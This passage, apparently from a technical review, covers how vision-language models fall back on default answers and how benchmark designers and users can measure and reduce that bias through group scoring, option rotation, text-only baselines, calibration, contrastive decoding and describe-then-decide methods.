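| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 90.4% |

BLIP-2 scored above chance on individual items but below chance on groups, which is strong evidence that it often repeated an answer. GPT-4o's group score is 42 points lower than its accuracy on individual items, but unrelated errors would account for 37 of those points, so a large drop alone does not show that a model has a default answer. o3's group score is almost exactly what its accuracy would predict. It could still have a mild default, because errors that cluster in the hardest groups raise the group score and could hide the effect.

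The researchers also adjusted the threshold between the two answers separately for each group, so that the model had to give each answer twice. GPT-4o's group score rose from 40.5% to 75.6%, so its probabilities evidently contained information that its normal answers did not reflect. But the adjustment also makes guessing easier, because it reduces the possible sets of answers from 16 to six. It relies on knowing that each answer is correct twice, which a user with a single photograph would not know.

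Some recent tests give partial credit instead. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) has groups of four related questions about a video. It squares the score for groups that test a single skill, and for groups that follow a chain of reasoning, it counts only the correct answers before the first mistake. *RAVEN-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar rules for aerial videos. A constant answer can still earn credit under these rules, so the scores need a constant baseline.

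Group scores also require more items to be as precise as pair scores. A test of 1,000 pendulum pairs has only 250 groups. If half the groups pass, the standard error is about 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 points for 50% accuracy on 1,000 pairs scored separately. Matching that precision would take 4,000 pairs.

Group scoring also makes mistakes in the answer key more serious, because one wrong key makes the whole group impossible to pass. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, had people recheck LVBench, a widely used test of long videos, and corrected 20.5% of its keys. If errors were that common and occurred at random, about 60% of groups of four would contain at least one. A designer who plans to score groups should have the keys checked independently and also publish the accuracy on individual items.

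### Rotate the options and reword the question

A model may favour a letter or a place in the list instead of a particular answer. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) therefore asks each question once for every option, moving the options along by one place each time, and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Under this rule, OpenFlamingo v2's score fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, and GPT-4v's fell by 10.8 points to 74.3%. OpenFlamingo rarely chose the correct option in every order, but this does not show that it preferred a letter, because random guessing would also cause a large drop.

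Rotating the options does not lower the score of a model that favours a particular answer. A model that chooses "light position" wherever it appears in the list will be right in every rotation when the light is the target, so it keeps its 25%. The designer therefore has to combine rotation with balancing or grouping. In a grouped test, the order of the options can stay the same within each group and change between groups. A model that always chooses option A then gives the same answer to all four pairs in a group, so it can never pass.

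Evidence on how much option order still matters is mixed. Piercy and colleagues shuffled the options on six video benchmarks and, separately, replaced the option letters with numbers. Neither change moved Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy by more than 1.3 points on any benchmark. But in *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried eight option orders with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. Its chosen answer changed on a median of 37% of items, while its accuracy varied by a median of only 5 points. Accuracy can stay almost level while many answers change if the gains and losses cancel out, so Gemini's steady accuracy does not prove that its individual answers were stable.

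Requiring a model to answer a four-option question correctly in every rotation of the options can quadruple the number of queries, although the tester can stop after the first mistake. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) found that model rankings were broadly the same with and without this requirement, and concludes that a single order is enough for a fair comparison, but this applies only to rankings, not to scores. The requirement also becomes stricter as the number of options grows. For questions with more than four options, *MangaUB* (2024) adds a milder score that takes the model's most frequent answer across the rotations. An alternative that needs fewer queries is to give each item or group one order and make sure that each answer appears equally often in each position.

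Rewording questions guards against other biases, such as a tendency to answer "yes". The older MME benchmark includes two questions about the same fact, one with the correct answer "yes" and the other "no". Each new wording needs checking because it may change the question's meaning or difficulty.

Requiring success on every variation would be too strict. Four pairs, four option orders and two wordings make 32 answers per group, and a model that was right 99% of the time would pass only about 72% of groups. A better rule requires all four pairs to be right and averages the results over the orders and wordings.

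### Run baselines before release

Besides calculating the best constant answer for each kind of question, the designer can run several models without the images to find out how much they can answer from the text alone.

Piercy and colleagues did this for the six video benchmarks. Without the video, Gemini 3.6 Flash kept about half of its accuracy on average. That figure overstates the problem, because guessing alone would earn part of the score. Counting only accuracy above chance, the model kept 29%. Results varied considerably across benchmarks. On EgoSchema, where chance is 20.0%, the model scored 47.6% without the video and 80.6% with it. On Perception Test, it scored 37.8% without the video, only about six points above chance.

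Song and colleagues audited 115 video benchmarks with methods that included always choosing the most common option position, giving a model only the options, and giving it both the question and the options. On 35 benchmarks, a method that used no video frames came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy with the video. The share was 19% among benchmarks released up to 2024 and 34% among those from 2025 and 2026. They suggest that questions written with language models may be partly responsible. But some benchmarks met the criterion because Gemini scored close to chance even with the video, so they may have been too hard rather than answerable from their text.

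Many designers remove questions that models can answer without the images. *DatBench* (2026) used 27 models for this and reports that over 70% of the questions in its "General" category were answerable without the image. Such filtering can also remove questions that a model answered correctly by luck. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested without images or other media, passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times. Repeating the test helps to distinguish lucky guesses from questions whose text gives away the answer.

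Repetition does not help if the model has a default answer, and filtering can then unbalance a balanced test. Suppose a model that is not shown the images always answers "light position" in a test with 100 pairs for each target. It will be right on all 100 pairs where the light is the target. Removing those pairs would leave a test in which "light position" is never correct and any other constant answer scores 33%. The designer should check which answers the filter removes, remove whole groups instead of single items, and rebalance the test afterwards.

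### Train a model on the test questions

A zero-shot test without images measures what a model can already answer, but not what it could learn from patterns in the test. Brown and colleagues therefore propose training a text-only model on the test itself. They split the questions into five parts, train the model on four of them, with the options and correct answers included, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until every part has been used for scoring. The procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos of rooms.

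This training raised the text-only model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7. The model could have learned, for example, that "2" is correct for over half of the counting questions. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, its score barely changed, from 34.2 to 33.6. However, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. A model can therefore use general knowledge to answer questions without the images even when the test has few patterns to learn, so the designer needs both kinds of baseline.

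The researchers then made VSI-Bench-Debiased by removing 54% of the questions with hand-written rules based on the answer statistics. A model trained on 10,000 similar questions scored 32.0 without video, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with video, down from 57.1. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, so the choice of questions widened the gap, not the smaller size of the test.

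The gap barely changed, however, for models that had scored lowest without the video on the original test. The filtering also changed the mix of questions, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the filtered test separately rather than as a replacement for VSI-Bench. They did not repeat their text-only training on the filtered test, and they warn that removing questions can create new answer patterns.

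### Report the balanced and the natural mix

One objection to balancing is that some answers are more common than others. Most bananas are yellow, and a model that guesses "yellow" when a photograph is too dark to judge will usually be right in ordinary use. A balanced test would penalise that sensible guess, and its score could be a poor estimate of how often the model will be wrong in practice.

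A benchmark should report results for both mixes because they serve different purposes. A balanced or grouped test is better for finding out whether a model's answers follow the image, while a random sample of real cases is better for estimating its error rate in a particular use. Results from the random sample should appear alongside the score of the best constant answer. If the light were the target in 70% of pairs, for example, the invented pendulum model's 61.7% would be lower than the 70% scored by always answering "light position".

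The recall for each answer on a balanced test can predict the natural score only if the items are about as hard as real cases. NaturalBench would be unsuitable because it uses pairs of photographs chosen because earlier models had confused them. A natural sample avoids this problem but contains few examples of rare answers. If the light were the target in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the rest were split evenly, each of the other three targets would have only 100 pairs, compared with 250 in a balanced test of the same size.

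## Reducing default answers in the model

To reduce default answers, a user can change the prompt, correct the answer probabilities, split the question into parts or train the model further. The remedies that take less work often replace one default with another.

### Instructions and solved examples

The easiest remedy to try is an extra sentence in the prompt. Wu and Latecki told six models to check the image carefully before answering a comparison question. In a separate run, they told the models to answer only from what was visible, not from what was typical. Average accuracy was 73.9% with either instruction and 74.0% with neither.

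Solved examples show the model the format and several permitted answers in use. Komanduri and colleagues put two, four or eight randomly chosen examples before each question about the intervention target. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models they tested.

| Model and system | No examples | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, robot arm | 10.5 | 43.1 | 55.1 | 66.1 |
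| Gemini 2.0 Flash, pendulum | 39.4 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, robot arm | 32.1 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, pendulum | 44.3 | 29.5 | 27.4 | 26.2 |
| OpenFlamingo, robot arm | 9.8 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 32.3 |
| IDEFICS2, robot arm | 10.2 | 30.3 | 31.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2, robot arm | 66.1 | 43.7 | 30.3 | – |

Gemini's gain on the robot arm is too large to be explained by a new default answer. Always giving the single most common correct answer would score about 35%, based on the earlier estimate of how often each variable is the target.

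The gains of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2 are much weaker evidence of improvement. A model that copied the answer from one randomly chosen example would score about 29% on the robot arm, by the same estimate, and 25% on the pendulum. These two models may therefore have switched from answering "robot arm" to repeating an answer from the prompt. Copying would also explain why Qwen2.5-VL fell to 26.2% on the pendulum.

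Komanduri and colleagues then chose the examples so that every variable was the target at least once, but this did not improve performance. They observed that Qwen2.5-VL relied heavily on the first example, which would explain why balancing the examples did not help.

The researchers also tried step-by-step prompting. The model first wrote out its reasoning about the objects, then the researchers added this text to the prompt and asked for the final answer. Qwen2.5-VL became much better at naming the target on the robot arm. Gemini improved on the pendulum and water systems but got worse on the robot arm. Komanduri and colleagues suggest that the long reasoning may have taken up too much of the model's context, the amount of input it can handle at once. That seems unlikely for Gemini 2.0 Flash, since they list its context length as a million tokens.

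### Calibration

Calibration corrects the probabilities instead of the prompt. It divides each answer's probability by an estimate of the model's preference for that answer, q(y), then rescales the results to sum to one:

p′(y) ∝ p(y | I, Q) / q(y)^α

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The exponent α sets the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

In the earlier pendulum example, the model preferred "light position" from the text alone, and the pictures added too little evidence to change its answer. The table shows the full correction for a pair in which the shadow's length is the target.

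| | light position | shadow length | each other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the pictures | 33.0% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Probability with a content-free input | 35.5% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| First row divided by second | 0.93 | 1.26 | 0.93 |
| Rescaled to sum to 100% | 23.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% |

"Shadow length" now has the highest probability. The correction works equally well for the other targets, so accuracy on a balanced test rises from 25% to 100%. The evidence from the pictures had always favoured the correct answer, and the correction removed the preference that outweighed it without changing the model's vision.

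The model's average probabilities over the test can replace its probabilities for the content-free input. On a balanced version of this test, the averages would be 35.4% for "light position" and 21.5% for each of the other answers, so the result would be almost the same.

Both versions come from research on text-only language models, which *Where the Image Sits* (2026) cites. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced contextual calibration, which uses content-free inputs. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses the average over a set of real inputs. A third method, PriDe, comes from *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). PriDe estimates a model's preference for option letters by rotating the options on a few questions, then removes that preference from the model's answers to the rest.

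Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, tested these ideas on VLMs. Two of the tasks had the same options for every image: ten types of land use in satellite photographs (the EuroSAT dataset) and 26 breeds in photographs of pets. For four Qwen models, dividing by the average over the test raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.5 points, compared with 0.2 to 4.0 points when the average came from separate photographs.

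The same method failed on A-OKVQA, where each question has its own options and occurs only once, so there is no average to take for an individual question. Averaging over all the questions instead gave a value for each answer that correlated strongly with how often that answer was correct (0.83 to 0.86). Dividing by this average therefore removed useful knowledge, and each model lost a net 2 to 15 correct answers.

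Gray images gave even less consistent results. The smallest Qwen model gained 10.5 points on EuroSAT, from 52.4% to 62.9%, because it overused "brushland" with both gray and real images. The other three models lost 2.4 to 3.5 points. One of them favoured "lake/sea" on gray images but overused other classes on real photographs. On A-OKVQA, all four models lost 4.2 to 8.6 points. They could answer 41% to 45% of the questions correctly with only a gray image, so their preferences on gray images reflected knowledge as well as bias.

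Zhang recommends gray-image calibration only for fixed lists, and only if the model favours the same answer on gray and real images and its preference on gray images is not too concentrated. This rule comes from the same results it explains, so it needs testing on new data.

### When calibration does harm

Dividing each answer's probability by its average over the test pushes the predictions towards an even split, which is a mistake if the correct answers are unevenly split. Suppose that light position is the target in 70% of pairs and each of the other three variables in 10%, and that a model has no default and its probabilities are accurate. Its average probabilities are then also 70% and 10%. For one kind of pair, it gives "light position" 60%, "shadow length" 20% and the other two names 10% each. Full calibration turns these into ratios of 0.86, 2.0 and 1.0, so the answer changes from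 "light position", which is right for 60% of these pairs, to "shadow length", which is right for 20%.

An uneven test can also make a one-sided correction look better than it is. *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) tests a method that revises some answers to reduce the influence of common sense. Among questions about pictures that defied common sense, the correct answer was "no" for 218 and "yes" for 12. With the method, a Qwen model's accuracy rose by 26.1 points on the "no" questions and fell by 16.7 points on the "yes" questions. It answered about 57 more of the "no" questions correctly and two fewer of the "yes" questions, so its overall accuracy rose by about 24 points. A simple shift towards "no" could produce the same pattern, and 12 questions are too few to rule that out.

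A flatter prediction distribution is not evidence of better vision either. The invented model that named the light for 640 of 1,000 pairs had a total variation distance (TV) of 0.39 from the truth distribution and an accuracy of 34.2%. Changing a random 390 of those 640 answers to the other three names, so that each name appeared 250 times, would reduce TV to zero but also lower accuracy to about 31% on average.

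Tuning a correction on the test's own answers leaks the distribution of correct answers into the model's score. Wu and Latecki reached 83.0% accuracy with thresholds fitted to the test's correct answers. When they fitted the same kind of thresholds to separate development questions, accuracy on the test was only 68.5%, compared with 72.4% for the uncorrected answers. Anyone who tunes a correction should therefore use separate items.

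### Averaging over orders and wordings

If a model favours a position in the list of options, a user can ask the question once for each rotation of the list and average each option's log probabilities. This cancels the preference exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to the score of the option in it. Zhang tested the method on 28 combinations of Qwen model and dataset, and accuracy rose in 24, stayed the same in two and fell in two. Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, also report better accuracy and consistency from correcting the option scores.

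Rotation needs as many queries as there are options, and it does not correct a preference for the phrase "light position". It can also remove a position preference that happened to help. On EuroSAT, one model's preference for early positions favoured "annual crop", the first option. After averaging, recall for annual crop fell from 55% to 36%, while recall for pasture, the sixth option, rose from 30% to 51%. Overall accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.5%, although a drop of that size could be due to the particular classes in the test.

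Averaging over different wordings can show which answers to distrust. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o's probabilities to rank its answers from most to least certain. The AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer ranks above a wrong one, was 0.72 when they repeated one prompt ten times and 0.78 when they averaged over ten altered prompts. On a second dataset it rose from 0.60 to 0.65. A user could have a person check the least certain answers.

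### Visual contrastive decoding

Visual contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once with the image and once with a copy obscured by random noise. Leng, Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to stop models from mentioning objects that are not in the picture. If z(y | I) is the score of answer y with the image and z(y | I*) its score with the noisy copy, the new score is

z′(y) = (1 + α) z(y | I) − α z(y | I*).

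Answers that the model favours even without a clear image should become less probable. The method also excludes any token that was originally much less probable than the top one.

If the score with the image is the sum of a default preference and the visual evidence, and the noisy copy leaves only the preference, then the formula multiplies the evidence by 1 + α and leaves the preference unchanged. In the pendulum example, "light position" keeps its default advantage of 0.5. With α = 1, the evidence for the correct answer grows from 0.3 to 0.6, which is enough for the model to choose it. With α = 0.5, the evidence grows only to 0.45, and the model still answers "light position".

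Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* that real models do not fit even this favourable description. They asked LLaVA-1.5 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a photograph, and the object was absent in half of them. When the model answered "yes", the method raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by an average of 3.60 if the object was present and 3.32 if it was absent. It pushed 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes".

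A likely reason is that noise hides objects, which biases the model towards "no" on the noisy copy. Subtracting that bias favours "yes" whether or not the object is there. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) had already found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that contrastive decoding moves answers towards "yes". Contrastive decoding therefore helps mainly when a model already says "no" too often.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the correction with a single number, added to the "yes" score for every question. The best number gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than all three contrastive methods they tested and the 85.49% from ordinary greedy decoding. They chose the number on the test itself, which slightly inflates its accuracy. Still, a number that contains no information about the images should not have matched a method that responds to each image. Their analysis of yes-or-no answers covers one old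 model, so newer ones could behave differently.

### Describing first and deciding without the image

The strongest recent results come from splitting the question. Wu and Latecki had found that models often describe two objects correctly and still compare them wrongly, so their method takes the comparison away from the image. For the question "Is the motorcycle different in color than the sky?", it works as follows:

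1. A program reads the two objects and the property from the question.
2. The model sees the image and describes the motorcycle's color, then the sky's color in a new conversation. Neither prompt contains the original question.
3. A fixed rule compares the two descriptions. Alternatively, the model answers the original question from the descriptions, without the image.
4. The program averages the resulting probabilities with those of the model's direct answer and picks the highest.

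If the model answers "cannot tell" or the program can't read the question, the direct answer stands.

Wu and Latecki compared this method with several others on 957 comparison questions. For each of the other methods, they reported the result from the best setting they tried.

| Method | Models | Direct answer | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over both option orders | 6 | 74.0% | 74.4% |
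| Majority vote over three wordings | 8 | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| Calibration with a gray image | 8 | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 8 | 72.3% | 71.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8 | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Describe and answer in one reply | 8 | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Average with a second model's answer | 8 | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Describe first, decide without the image | 8 | 72.4% | 83.2% |

Always answering "different" would score 76.8% on these questions, so a score of 83.2% is only 6.4 points higher. The models' improvement on both kinds of pair is better evidence. On the 670 questions that the program could read, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 71.0% on matching pairs and from 72.2% to 88.6% on differing ones. When the researchers asked about each pair in opposite wordings, the share of contradictory answers fell from 31.4% to 3.4%.

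Averaging cannot change the answer chosen by the fixed rule. The rule gives its answer a probability of 100%, so even if the model gave that option only 10% when answering directly, the average would be 55%. Averaging matters only when the model itself chooses an answer from the descriptions, because it may be unsure. On ARO, a benchmark about which object has which property, accuracy was 94.8% for direct answers, 93.8% for the model's answers from the descriptions and 96.0% when the two sets of probabilities were averaged.

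Giving the model its own descriptions and asking again with the image in view works much less well than the rule. Across seven models, on questions with both descriptions available, direct answers were 73.2% accurate and the rule was 88.1% accurate. Giving the descriptions back raised accuracy by only 6.8 points over direct answers. The models followed their descriptions 92.2% of the time when these agreed with the direct answer, but only 78.7% when they disagreed, which is the only case where a description can correct an error.

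In 571 of the cases where the descriptions contradicted the direct answer, both descriptions matched the dataset's annotations. The models failed to follow them in 112 of these cases with the image and in none without it, so errors in the descriptions do not fully explain the failures. Seeing the image seems to lead a model to answer the original question from scratch, with its usual bias. This may also explain why step-by-step prompting helped so unevenly in CausalVLBench, which fed the models' reasoning back into a prompt that still contained the images.

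With this method, Qwen2.5-VL answered "cannot tell" for 46% of the objects and gained only 2.3 points, although it gained 6.8 with another model's descriptions. All eight models were still more accurate on differing pairs than on matching ones. The rule probably adds to this gap in accuracy, because it has no list of synonyms and so treats "gray" and "silver" as different.

The method applies only to questions whose answer follows from one short description of each object. That covers comparisons of color, number or position, but not questions such as what a person is about to do. Wu and Latecki also ran the method on all 10,119 GQA questions about 318 test images, and only 326 of these compare properties in this way. Accuracy on those rose by 8.8 points, which adds about 0.3 points to the overall score. The pendulum question could in principle be split into descriptions of each variable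 in each picture, but Wu and Latecki did not test questions about causes.

A corrected score measures the model together with its correction. For questions about position, all eight models used object locations from Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on one such benchmark rose from 58.0% to 95.5%, largely because Qwen2.5-VL had located the objects. A report should also give the direct score and name any other models or tools used.

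### Helping the model notice other objects

Correcting the decision can't help if the image encoder has lost the relevant object. Chew and colleagues used a separate program to find the objects in each photograph and draw red boxes around them. The effect on CLIP-type encoders' accuracy for off-centre objects ranged from a loss of 10.1 points to a gain of 40.0.

For the larger OpenAI CLIP, the boxes reduced the accuracy gap between central and off-centre objects from 17.5 to 10.9 points, but only because accuracy on central objects fell. Accuracy on off-centre objects stayed at 76.7%, so measuring only the bias would have made this look like an improvement.

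Chen and colleagues trained a recogniser to report less prominent objects, without using labelled photographs. They cut random pieces out of each photograph and had CLIP score every piece separately. A small object fills more of a piece than of the whole photograph, and the most prominent object is often missing from the piece or incomplete. The method subtracts a fixed margin from the scores for pieces, then keeps the highest score for each kind of object from the whole photograph or any piece. The recogniser is trained with these scores as labels. The researchers report better results than earlier label-free methods on four datasets. Their recogniser lists objects and does not answer questions, so the results do not show whether the same training would weaken a VLM's default answers.

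### Training the model

Training takes the most resources but adds no steps when the model answers. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) describes training a VLM on text, without images, about situations that defy common sense. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on pictures of such situations from 66.8% to 80.4%. Qwen3-VL-32B, which is four times the size, scored 71.3% without this training.

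The paper also reports that "prior-bias" fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. This adds little to the accuracy figures, because accuracy and prior-bias sum to 98–99% both before and after training. The model makes fewer errors, but nearly all of them still seem to be the answer that common sense suggests. Training of this kind could also teach a model to expect the unusual, so the model needs testing on ordinary pictures too.

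Another approach is to train the model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) produces the rejected responses by hiding random parts of the image, so the model has to rely on what the words suggest. The most common method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

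DPO can strengthen the reliance on text that it is supposed to reduce. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) measures how much training improved a model's predictions of responses, both with the image and with the text alone. During ordinary instruction training, the gains were almost identical. During DPO, the gain for preferred responses was larger with the text alone. A model can evidently meet much of the training goal by learning which wording people prefer. Using the same two responses with two images, and swapping which response is preferred, would block this shortcut for the same reason that grouped scoring blocks a constant answer.

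One-sided training pairs can also move a bias instead of removing it. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,834 questions, each with a picture of a passage that supported a false answer. The preferred response was always the true answer, which contradicted the picture. After training, the model relied less on the picture when the inputs came in one order, but more on the text in the other order.
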